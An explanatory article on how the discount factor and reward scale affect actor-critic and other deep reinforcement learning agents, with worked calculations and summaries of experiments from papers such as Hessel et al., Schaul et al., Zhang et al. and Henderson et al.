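# How Sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning Is to the Discount Factor and Reward Scale, and Why Tuning Them by Hand Makes It Unreliable

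## How an actor-critic agent uses rewards and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and receives a number called the reward after every action. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and training adjusts the network's weights, often over millions of steps.

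Before training starts, an engineer has to fix a number of settings, called hyperparameters, by hand. Two of them, the discount factor and the reward scale, have a large effect on whether the agent learns anything. The discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The reward scale is the typical size of the rewards, or the constant by which the engineer multiplies them. Values that work well on one task often fail on another, mostly because of the arithmetic of the learning rule. This is easy to see in the actor-critic agent, a common design.

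### States, policies and returns

At each step the agent is in some state s, which describes its situation, such as the position and speed of a robot's joints. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Its policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Tasks can come in episodes that end, like games, or go on indefinitely, like keeping a machine running.

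What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of future rewards with a smaller weight on the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

If the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 4 and no more follow, the return is 4.24 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 but only 2 with γ = 0.5. A task that ends can use γ = 1, which means no discounting, but a task that never ends needs γ below 1 because otherwise the return can grow without limit. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the discount factor is part of the objective, so an engineer who changes γ also changes what counts as good behaviour.

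The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. This is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account: 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A reward at the horizon still has about a third of the weight of an immediate one, and the weight keeps shrinking beyond that. Small differences in γ can greatly change the weight of a distant reward. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.00003 at γ = 0.9, 0.37 at 0.99 and 0.90 at 0.999.

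Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent can have 1 point now or 2 points ten steps later. Waiting is worth 2γ¹⁰, so it is better only if γ exceeds about 0.933. At γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.70 and the best policy takes the 1 point now, while at γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 1.81 and the best policy waits. Both choices are correct because each value of γ defines a different objective.

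The preferred action can also change more than once as γ increases. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a fork where one branch gives an immediate reward of 10 and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch has a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, discounting shrinks the 50 too much, and above it, the −50 cancels too much of the 50.

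They also trained a simple table-based learner on three small grid worlds with a range of discount factors. The best effective horizons were 16 and 32 steps for gathering 40 scattered items, and 128 for reaching a distant jackpot that disappears after a time limit. For reaching a goal while avoiding lava, horizons from 32 to 512 all did well. The exact peaks are rough because each setting had only five seeds. A horizon of 32 would have been tolerable in all three tasks, but finding that out required running the sweep.

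*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when a task must end within a fixed number of steps and the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, the task has a critical discount factor below 1. Above it, the policy that is best with discounting is also best without. The critical value depends on the delays in the task. In the example of 1 point now against 2 points later, it is 0.933 for a ten-step wait and 0.9993 for a thousand-step wait.

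### The actor and the critic

The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. An actor-critic agent learns a policy and an estimate of the value at the same time. The actor is the policy, with weights θ. The critic, with weights w, predicts V(s). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the idea goes back to a two-part system that Barto and colleagues used in 1983 to balance a pole. The attraction is that the agent does not have to wait until the end of an episode to find out whether an action was any good. It can compare the critic's prediction before the action with what the reward and the critic's next prediction add up to. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

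δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Say the critic predicts 5 for the current state and 6 for the next one, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 5.4 − 5 = 1.4, so the step went better than the critic had predicted. Both parts learn from this one number:

critic: w ← w + η₁ · δ · ∇V(s)

actor: θ ← θ + η₂ · δ · ∇log π(a|s)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the learning rates, small numbers that set how far each update moves the weights. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity written after it fastest. The critic's rule takes one gradient descent step on the squared loss ½δ², with the target r + γV(s′) held fixed. The actor's rule makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative, and the size of its update is proportional to the size of δ.

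The TD error δ is the right signal for the actor because it estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. If the critic is accurate, the average of δ over many tries of the same action in the same state equals the advantage. Many agents add up several real rewards before using the critic's prediction, as in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019), but the structure stays the same. In every version, the target contains the critic's own prediction for a later state, so it changes as the critic learns.

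### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Now multiply every reward by the same positive constant c. Every return becomes c times larger, so a policy that beat another before still beats it, and the best policy is the same. On paper the operation means no more than quoting prices in cents instead of euros. (Adding a constant is another matter: as *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) points out, a shift in the rewards changes the best policy once episodes can truly end.)

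In training the constant does not drop out. Take a critic that has already adjusted to the new units, so that it predicts cV(s) where it used to predict V(s). The new TD error is

cr + γcV(s′) − cV(s) = cδ

and because the actor's rule multiplies its step by the TD error, the actor now moves c times as far at the same learning rate.

For example, an agent might have two actions, each with probability one half, and store its policy as two preference numbers whose difference determines the probabilities through the logistic function. With a learning rate of 0.1 and δ = 1, one update opens a gap of 0.1 between the preferences and raises the probability of the action just taken from 0.5 to 0.525. With c = 100, the same experience opens a gap of 10 and raises the probability to 0.99995, so after a single lucky reward the agent will try the other action only about once in 22,000 attempts. With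 c = 0.01, the probability rises only to 0.50025, and learning is a hundred times slower.

Many agents carry a guard against this sort of premature certainty, an entropy bonus. Entropy, H, measures how random the policy is, and the bonus adds αH to the actor's objective, where the weight α is the temperature. The actor then moves along δ∇log π + α∇H. After the change of units this becomes

cδ∇log π + α∇H = c · [δ∇log π + (α/c)∇H]

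so next to the rewards the bonus counts only 1/c as much as before. Hessel and colleagues used an entropy weight of 0.01 for their Atari agent. Had they multiplied the rewards by ten, it would have worked like a weight of 0.001. The reward scale thus acts as an inverse temperature, which soft actor-critic, an agent built around the entropy bonus, makes its central setting.

The critic's squared loss grows faster still, since ½(cδ)² is c² times ½δ². Often the actor and the critic share most of their network and train on one combined loss, with fixed weights that an engineer picked at some particular reward scale. A new scale then shifts the balance between the terms:

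| Rewards multiplied by | Actor term grows by | Critic loss grows by | Entropy bonus grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the critic's loss almost entirely determines the updates to the shared layers, and the entropy bonus is negligible. In the top row, the entropy bonus outweighs the reward signal, so the policy tends to stay near random.

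Lowering the learning rate does not fix this under plain gradient descent, because different layers of the critic need different rates. Suppose rewards are multiplied by c and the critic adjusts to the new scale only in its last layer. That layer's gradient and the change its weights must make both grow by a factor of c, so the old learning rate still suits it. In the layers below, the gradient from the critic's loss grows by a factor of c² while the required change stays the same, so the old rate is c² times too large.

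The description above assumes that the critic has learned the scale of the rewards. At the start of training it has not, because the size of a new network's outputs is unrelated to the task. If the rewards are much larger than those outputs, δ is almost pure reward, and if they are much smaller, δ is mostly noise from the untrained critic. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) hypothesizes that this mismatch is why PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, depends so heavily on reward scaling. On the simulated bodies Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, scaling the rewards more than doubled PPO's average reward, and scaling by a simple constant worked as well as a more complicated scheme. Scaling also smoothed the distribution of advantages, as the hypothesis predicts, but the paper leaves open whether initializing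 the critic better would work as well.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied the rewards by 1,000 in Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. A2C, a standard actor-critic agent, scored 0.002 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. The same agent scored 0.996 with PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets using running statistics of the returns. PopArt did not help at very small reward scales, where both versions stayed near zero.

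### What the Adam optimiser cancels

Few deep agents apply the plain update rules directly. Most pass the gradient through an optimiser, usually Adam, the method of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*. For each weight in the network, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes c times larger, m grows by c and so does √v, and the ratio stays put. Kingma and Ba showed this for ε = 0, along with a useful corollary: in ordinary conditions the step is never much larger than the learning rate η, whatever the units of the loss.

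Adam's rescaling matters a great deal on Atari, a benchmark of 57 video games whose scores differ by many orders of magnitude. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) tried simpler optimisers without this rescaling in a large value-learning agent, which has a critic but no separate actor. The agent performed at about the level of random play at every learning rate they tried. They then returned to Adam and added their own scaling method, which divides each TD error by an estimate of its typical size. The extra scaling made no meaningful difference for an agent with a single value prediction, and they attribute this to Adam.

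Adam does not correct the balance between the terms of a combined loss, because it rescales only the sum of their gradients. At c = 100, the critic's gradient makes up nearly all of that sum, both before and after rescaling. Separate networks for actor and critic remove part of the problem, but the entropy bonus is part of the actor's objective and still loses weight as the rewards grow. Schaul and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance, though again with a purely value-based agent. They gave one network ten prediction heads, covering five discount factors from 0 to 1, each with raw rewards and with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Without scaling, the losses typically differed about a hundredfold between discounts, and by even more between raw and clipped rewards. The ten-headed agent, trained with Adam, then did no better than the single-headed one. When they scaled each head's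 errors separately, it improved by a wide margin across the 57 games. They used one seed per game, which is weak evidence for any individual game but less worrying for an aggregate result this clear.

Adam also works poorly when the gradient scale drifts during training, because its averages include old gradients. In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when gradients suddenly become much larger after a long steady period. With the default settings, the first step after the jump is √10, or about 3.2, times the intended size. Their formula implies that the steps keep growing to about 6.6 times the intended size around the twelfth update, and are still a quarter too large after a thousand. If the gradients instead shrink a hundredfold, the steps are about 1 percent of their intended size a hundred updates later, and take some 9,000 updates to recover.

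The model is deliberately simple, but Ellis and colleagues measured significant jumps in gradient size in real training runs whenever the target changed. Their one-line fix resets Adam's step counter at each new target. For DQN, another value-based agent, this raised the score on a set of ten Atari games from 28.8 to 65.7 percent of the human level. Part of that gain may arise because, when no jump occurs, the reset lowers and then raises the step size, much like a learning-rate schedule.

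Returns routinely change size during training, as the agent finds a new source of reward or as its policy improves and episodes get longer. In the runs of Schaul and colleagues, the loss on a single Atari game could rise or fall substantially over training. Asterix was an unusual case because its six-digit score counter resets at a million, so an agent that plays well enough receives a one-step reward of minus one million.

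Adam's small constant ε can make the step size depend on the reward scale. Kingma and Ba recommended 10⁻⁸, which is harmless for most gradients, but some agents use much larger values. With ε = 0.001, a steady gradient of 0.001 produces half the intended step. If smaller rewards reduce that gradient to 0.00001, the step is about 1 percent of the intended size. In their Atari data with ε = 0.001, Schaul and colleagues found that Adam took steps of about the same size for large losses but smaller steps for losses below roughly 1.

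Even where the cancellation works, a critic that has to reach predictions in the thousands needs more steps than one that only has to reach 1, because the step size no longer depends on the rewards.

### Why the two settings cannot be tuned separately

The discount factor γ and the reward scale together determine how large values can get. If no reward is larger than R in absolute size, no return can be larger than R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ). This limit is 100R at γ = 0.99 and 1,000R at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted therefore raises the largest possible value tenfold, as would making every reward ten times larger.

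How much of that tenfold increase appears in practice depends on the rewards. A constant reward at every step produces all of it. If the rewards are random and unrelated from step to step, the variance of the return is about 1/(1−γ) times the variance of the rewards, according to an approximation in the appendix of Schaul and colleagues. The typical spread of the returns then grows only with the square root of the horizon, by a factor of about 3.2. The paper therefore advises against dividing all returns by the effective horizon, which would often shrink them far too much.

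Larger returns tend to produce larger errors, which increase the actor's steps and give the critic loss more weight and the entropy bonus less. Hessel and colleagues also link the horizon to return size and return size to the learning rate, and conclude that tuning such settings means searching over their combinations. Trying five values each for the discount factor, reward scale, learning rate and entropy weight takes 625 training runs with one seed per combination.

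### The training discount and the final score

Agents train with a discount factor, but researchers usually score them by the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. An episode can be much longer than the agent's effective horizon. In the Atari setup of Schaul and colleagues, an episode may last 108,000 frames, and the agent chooses an action every four frames, so it makes up to 27,000 decisions. Their single-headed agent trained with γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 decisions, or little more than 1 percent of the longest episode.

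Hessel and colleagues note that training an agent on discounted rewards often yields a higher undiscounted score than training on the undiscounted score itself. Part of the reason is that the critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next state, so errors build up. If every target is off by the same small amount b, the prediction for a state is off by b plus γ times the error in the next prediction, which includes its own b, and so on. The total error is b/(1−γ), which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and 1,000b at γ = 0.999. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that researchers typically blame this build-up of bias for the problems with high discount factors, and that lower ones also have a regularising effect, meaning that they keep the agent from fitting noise.

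The trade-off also appears outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it runs. Larger discount factors helped them plan over the long runs this task requires, but learning was steadier at the common default of 0.99.

Lowering the discount factor doesn't work when the only reward is far away, as in tasks where the agent has to reach a distant goal. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end of a 1,000-step path, the return at the starting point is about 0.00004, which the critic would have to distinguish from zero.

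## A nine-state chain where both settings can be swept

The discount factor and the reward scale matter even in a task with nine states. Hessel and colleagues, at DeepMind, arranged the states in a row and let the agent move left or right. Every episode starts in the middle state and ends when the agent reaches either end. The agent loses 1 point for each move left and earns 2d/9 points for each move right, where d is the distance from the left end. It earns another 9 points for reaching the right end.

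In this rule, d could be the distance from the state before the move or the state after it. If it is the state before, the four steps from the middle to the right end earn 0.89, 1.11, 1.33 and 1.56 points, and the final 9 points bring the episode total to 13.89. Using the state after the move gives a total of 14.78. The figures below use the state before the move unless noted otherwise.

The agent was tabular A2C, which stores separate numbers for every state instead of using a neural network. Hessel and colleagues trained 20 copies with different seeds for 5,000 steps each and scored them by average reward per step. The best strategy is to walk right four times and start over, which earns about 3.5 points per step and completes 1,250 episodes in 5,000 steps.

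They first varied the discount factor. Values from 0.5 to 0.9 worked best, and performance fell off on both sides, with poor results already at 0.95. They then fixed γ at 0.8 and multiplied all rewards by a constant, while still reporting the score in the original units. Performance dropped rapidly once the constant was well above or well below 1. (Two automatic methods in the same figure, PopArt and a discount factor that the agent adjusts as it learns, were competitive with the best hand-picked values.)

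### Why a new learning rate would also have worked

Hessel and colleagues remark that tuning the learning rate separately for each reward scale would have solved the second problem in this small task. This follows from the scaling rules. The critic stores its values in a table, so its update is V(s) ← V(s) + η₁δ. If those values start at zero, multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies the values and TD errors by c, so the old learning rate η₁ still suits the critic.

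The actor's preferences should move as far as before, because the gaps between them determine the action probabilities. Each step is now c times as long, and dividing the actor's learning rate η₂ by c cancels this. If the agent has an entropy bonus, its weight has to be multiplied by c. With these changes, a run with rewards multiplied by 100 takes the same actions as a run with the original rewards and the same seed.

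An agent with one learning rate for both parts has no such exact fix, because dividing the rate by c would make the critic learn c times too slowly. A compromise can still work in a nine-state problem, but Hessel and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate is not enough for larger problems.

The reward sweep therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that a learning rate suited to one reward scale does not suit another, even in a task with no other difficulties.

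### When stepping back and forth beats finishing

The results of the discount sweep are harder to explain. One possible cause is a loop near the goal, which Hessel and colleagues do not discuss. The following calculation uses only their reward rules.

Suppose the agent stands next to the right end. Finishing is worth 1.56 + 9 = 10.56 points. It can also step left for −1 and then right again for 1.33, which gains 0.33 points per round trip, and repeat this forever. With γ = 1 the loop's return grows without limit, so an agent that maximises undiscounted reward should never finish. With a discount factor below 1, the loop is worth

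(−1 + 1.33γ)/(1 − γ²)

and this exceeds 10.56 only if γ is above 0.985. If d is the distance after the move, a round trip gains 0.56 points, finishing is worth 10.78, and the threshold drops to 0.976. Counting the left end as distance 1 on top of that lowers it to 0.967. So the loop becomes the better plan somewhere between 0.97 and 0.99. It is a terrible plan by the researchers' measure, since it earns 0.17 points per step where finishing and restarting earns 3.5.

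The loop does not explain the poor results at γ = 0.95, where it is worth 2.7 points against 10.6 for finishing. Finishing is worth more however distance is counted. Below the threshold, the best policy is to move right in every state, even at γ = 0, because moving right always gives a positive reward and moving left always gives −1. The agent was therefore learning towards the right behaviour at 0.95 and at the low discounts, but it learned that behaviour less well in 5,000 steps.

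A likely reason is that the discount factor changes how much return the agent loses by making a mistake, and the actor learns from that difference. Suppose the agent steps left once from the middle and then walks right to the goal. The table shows how much return it loses compared with walking right immediately, again calculated from the reward rules.

| Discount factor γ | Return when always moving right | Return lost by one step left | Loss as a share of the return |
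|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 213% |
| 0.5 | 3.10 | 2.99 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 5.94 | 3.56 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 8.04 | 3.36 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 10.66 | 2.43 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 12.20 | 1.56 | 13% |

The loss is largest at a discount factor of around 0.7, inside the range that worked best. At low discount factors, the 9 points at the end add little to the value of a state four steps away. At high ones, a step to the left only delays those points, which barely lowers their value. The returns also keep growing as the discount factor rises, and so does the random variation from the agent's exploratory moves.

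This account is incomplete because the table assumes an agent that already mostly moves right. For an agent that still moves at random, the loss from a step left keeps rising with the discount factor, from 1.89 at γ = 0 to 3.29 at 0.8 and 5.25 at 1. The shrinking loss could therefore explain why an agent with a high discount factor is slow to correct its last mistakes, but not why it would be slow to start learning. A longer training run might remove much of the difference.

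The range of 0.5 to 0.9 is not a guide for other tasks. It corresponds to effective horizons of 2 to 10 steps, which suits a goal four steps away, and Hessel and colleagues designed the chain to expose the limits of fixed settings. The sensitivity appears in a task small enough to check by hand, with no neural network, random transitions or hidden information that could explain it. The chain does not show how common or severe the problem is elsewhere. It also leaves out generalisation, since a table learns about each state separately, while a deep network's predictions for one state depend on what it learned about others.

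### Why a lower discount factor often helps learning

In the chain, a lower discount factor happened to make the right action easier to recognise. There are more general reasons why an agent may do better with a discount factor below the one that defines its task.

The simplest is variance. With random rewards, the variance of the return grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, so an agent with ten times the horizon needs about ten times as many samples for an equally precise average. Shortening the horizon introduces bias, because the agent then estimates the wrong quantity, though more precisely. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), which first appeared at a conference in 2000, measured both effects on a three-state chain, where the true policy gradient could be calculated. Raising the discount parameter made the estimates noisier but reduced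 the error that remained after a long run.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked this out for a planning agent that uses data to estimate how often each action leads to each next state, then computes the best policy for the estimated model. They distinguish the evaluation discount, which is part of the task and determines how good a policy really is, from the guidance discount, which the agent uses to compute the policy.

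Their main idea is that the guidance discount limits how many policies the agent can end up with. If the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities can be anything, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, the one that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). Errors in the estimated transitions then do no harm. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some set of transitions, and none drops out. Close to γ = 1 there are at least |A|^(|S|−2) of them, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the best available reward is not the same in every state. With two actions and nine states, that is at least 128 of the 512 possible policies. An agent with little data and a high discount can therefore overfit, as a very flexible curve can when fitted to a handful of points.

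They also proved a limit on the planning loss, which is the largest shortfall in value, over all states, compared with the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the agent has n samples of every action in every state, then with probability at least 1 − p

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π|/p)/(2n))

Here γₑ is the evaluation discount, γ is the guidance discount and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from using a γ below γₑ, which is zero when γ = γₑ. The second is the loss from estimation error, which rises steeply with γ and falls with more data, so the γ that minimises the sum increases as the data grow.

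The formula is nearly useless for predicting the actual size of the loss. With rewards up to 1 and γₑ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. But in a problem with ten states and two actions, with p = 0.05, the second term at γ = 0.99 stays above 100 until every action in every state has been sampled about a quarter of a million times. The formula does get the shape of the relationship between loss and γ right, and Jiang and colleagues checked that shape by experiment.

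The experiment used 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, all with an evaluation discount of 0.99. Each problem had 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps. As the guidance discount increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best value rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average stayed below about 0.65, far from 0.99. Three-fold cross-validation, which picks the discount by testing policies on held-out data, performed nearly as well as the best fixed value at every data set size.

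The same pattern appeared in a larger problem where the agent had a perfect simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures before each move. Looking ahead an intermediate number of steps gave the highest reward, and the best number of steps increased as the number of samples went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

All of this concerns agents that plan with a model. Most deep agents, including the actor-critic kind, learn values directly from TD errors. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact counterpart for them. The TD error with a low discount γ can be rewritten in terms of a higher one, γₑ:

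r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) · [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)]

The right-hand side is ordinary TD learning at the higher discount with three changes: a smaller learning rate, larger rewards and an extra term that pulls the prediction V(s) towards zero. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9, for instance, is the same as keeping it at 0.99, multiplying the rewards by 1.1 and the learning rate by 0.91, and subtracting 10 percent of the current prediction from every error. The extra term is a form of regularisation that discourages large predictions, which are often large by accident when there is little data. The two settings are also linked, because lowering the discount factor implicitly changes the reward scale.

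Amit and colleagues then tested TD3, an actor-critic agent for continuous control, on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer, used 20 seeds per setting and scored the final policy by undiscounted return. With 200,000 steps, discount factors around 0.99 were best. With fewer steps, lower ones generally did better, down to 0.8 in one experiment with the four-legged robot Ant. The results varied a lot between robots, and they recommend searching over discount factors for each environment and each amount of data. So a discount factor tuned for one robot may be wrong for the same robot with a different training budget.

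The distribution of the data matters as well as the amount. In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount helped most when the data covered the states evenly. The extra pull from a lower discount acts on a state's prediction only when the agent visits that state, so it has the least effect on rarely visited states, where the estimates are worst.

*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a planning agent, lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 leads to the same policy as keeping 0.99 and adding one invented observation for every ten real ones. The invented observations follow the same distribution of next states for every state and action. An action the agent has tried 1,000 times therefore receives 100 invented observations, and an action it has tried ten times receives one. It would make more sense to give more of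 them to the actions tried least. In the paper's experiments, adding the same number of invented observations to every action beat lowering the discount. Agents that learn from their own actions routinely produce uneven data, since they mostly visit the states their current policy prefers. In the chain, for example, an agent that has learned to walk right hardly ever sees the left half.

Planning over a short horizon can also lose reward that regularisation cannot recover, and the size of the loss depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, assumes a perfectly accurate model and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss. In the chain the loss is zero, because every discount factor below the loop's threshold has the same best policy. In a task whose only reward is a thousand steps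 away, a short horizon can lose the entire reward.

### Discounting in the critic but not in the actor

The actor's update rule includes the discount factor only through the critic's TD error. In theory, if the goal is to maximize the discounted return from the start of the episode, the update for an action at step t should also be multiplied by γᵗ, because the action can affect only rewards that already carry a weight of γᵗ or less. At γ = 0.99, this factor shrinks to 0.007 by step 500, so an agent that used it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

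Most implementations leave the factor out, and so do the update formulas of Hessel and colleagues. An agent walking right along their chain at γ = 0.5 should weight its four steps by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, but in practice it weights them equally.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) shows that this shortened update is not the gradient of any fixed quantity. It therefore lacks the usual guarantee that small enough steps keep improving something. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) adds that researchers have often mistaken the update for the gradient of the discounted return. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample in which following the update leads to a policy that is poor by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure.

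In many problems the damage is milder. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, proved that a tabular agent still reaches the best possible return without the factor γᵗ. The gap between the two update directions also shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, so the omission matters little when γ is close to 1. Dropping the factor can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how often and how early the best policy visits each state. The proofs assume that updates have no sampling noise and that the agent has some chance of starting in every state, and deep RL tasks rarely meet the second condition.

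Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on three simple tasks, with ten seeds per setting. The shortened update often learned faster at the lower discounts they tried, though in one task the corrected version sometimes improved faster at first.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why the theoretically wrong version does so well in practice. They ran PPO on MuJoCo robots, with 30 runs per setting, and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. Otherwise, a discount factor might look bad only because its larger returns needed a smaller learning rate.

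They first asked why a discounted critic helps when the goal is the undiscounted return. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, the actor used no γᵗ factor, and the critic's discount γ was 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually reduced performance. Variance could explain this, since the critic in PPO learns from long sums of rewards. To test this, they switched to one-step targets, which vary much less. The undiscounted critic improved in four tasks, but a discount below 1 still worked better.

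Next they gave the critic extra samples by trying several actions from the same state and averaging the resulting targets, which should reduce the noise further. The extra samples did almost no harm at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 they made performance much worse in four of six tasks. The extra targets rely on the critic's predictions for states it has not trained on, so the result suggests that an undiscounted critic generalises poorly.

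To separate the length of the horizon from the noise, Zhang and colleagues replaced the discount with a hard cut-off. Their critic predicts the sum of the next H rewards. It learns the H-step prediction from the (H−1)-step prediction, and so on down to one step, so it needs a separate output for every horizon up to H. When the network had only those H outputs, the best H was usually shorter than the full episode. When the network always had to learn all 1,024 outputs, the advantage of a short horizon disappeared and H = 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. The short-horizon predictions were the same in both cases, but in the second case the shared layers below them also had to support the long-horizon predictions.

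Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that long-horizon values are harder for a network to represent. A calculation without any sampling also supports this. They took a simple process with 100 states, described each state by 30 random features, and computed how closely the best weighted sum of the features could match the true values. The average error grew with the discount factor. The process was invented and its features were random, and they do not claim that higher discounts always make representation harder.

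Their second question was about the missing factor γᵗ. The goal here was the discounted return, so in theory γᵗ clearly belongs in the update. They compared PPO with and without it in 12 tasks, each pairing a robot (Ant or HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner) with a discount factor. Ordinary PPO, which omits γᵗ, earned a higher discounted return in 8 of the 12.

One explanation is that the network still learns something useful about the robot from the later steps, even if they barely count towards the score. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built an agent with two policies on top of one shared network. The first chooses the actions and learns with the correct weight γᵗ. The second learns with the remaining weight, 1 − γᵗ, and never acts, so it can influence behaviour only through the shared layers. This agent improved on the corrected PPO in all 8 tasks where ordinary PPO had done better,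 and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them.

They then made the later steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward once γᵗ falls below 0.05, which takes about 300 steps at γ = 0.99 and 29 at γ = 0.9. This hardly changes the discounted score, but an agent that weights all steps equally now spends much of its training learning to do the opposite of what it should do at the start. Ordinary PPO did much worse than both the corrected version and the agent with two policies in 10 of the 12 tasks.

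## DDPG on HalfCheetah: rewards multiplied by a constant

Agents built from neural networks have no exact fix for a change of reward scale like the one in the nine-state chain, where the right pair of learning rates would have undone it. The best-known demonstration is from 2017 and used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), then a standard agent for simulated robots.

### How DDPG learns

A robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, such as how hard to drive each joint, so the agent cannot store a separate probability for every action. DDPG's actor is a network μ(s) that outputs a single action for each state. Its critic predicts Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and following the actor afterwards. The agent adds random noise to its actions so that it tries new ones, stores every step in a memory called a replay buffer, and trains on random batches from that memory.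 For each stored step, the critic moves its prediction towards the target

y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

where Q′ and μ′ are slow copies of the critic and the actor. After every update, each copy moves a small fraction of the way towards the original, so the target does not jump each time the critic changes.

The actor improves by climbing the critic's gradient:

θ ← θ + η₂ · ∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), with a = μ(s)

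Here ∇ₐQ is the slope of the predicted return as the action changes. If the critic predicts a higher return for slightly more force at the knee, the update makes the actor apply slightly more force there. The actor never uses the reward directly, so it has no other signal to correct the errors of a badly fitted critic.

In theory, DDPG should be less sensitive to the reward scale than the agents described so far, because it has no entropy bonus and its actor and critic are separate networks with separate losses. Once the critic has adjusted to rewards multiplied by c, the gradient ∇ₐQ is c times larger, but Adam, the usual optimiser for DDPG, cancels that factor in the actor's updates. Any remaining effect has to come from the critic.

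### The rescaling experiment

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained DDPG with every reward multiplied by a constant. They used HalfCheetah and Hopper, a one-legged body that falls over easily. The constants ranged from below 0.01 to at least 10, with five seeds per setting. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the discount factor was 0.995. They ran every reward scale with and without layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, separately for each input.

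On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn at reward scales below 0.01. Very small scales also hurt it on Hopper, while 1 and 10 often worked well. Beyond that there was no consistent pattern, and the effect of a scale depended on the robot and on whether layer normalisation was used. Henderson and colleagues recommend retuning the reward scale whenever DDPG serves as a baseline, the established method against which researchers compare a new one.

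Five seeds are enough to show whether DDPG learns at a given reward scale, but not to rank the scales that work. With the default settings and a scale of 1, DDPG averaged 5,037 points on HalfCheetah, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. On Hopper it averaged 1,632, with an interval from 607 to 2,370. With intervals this wide, a gap of a thousand points between two scales could easily be due to chance.

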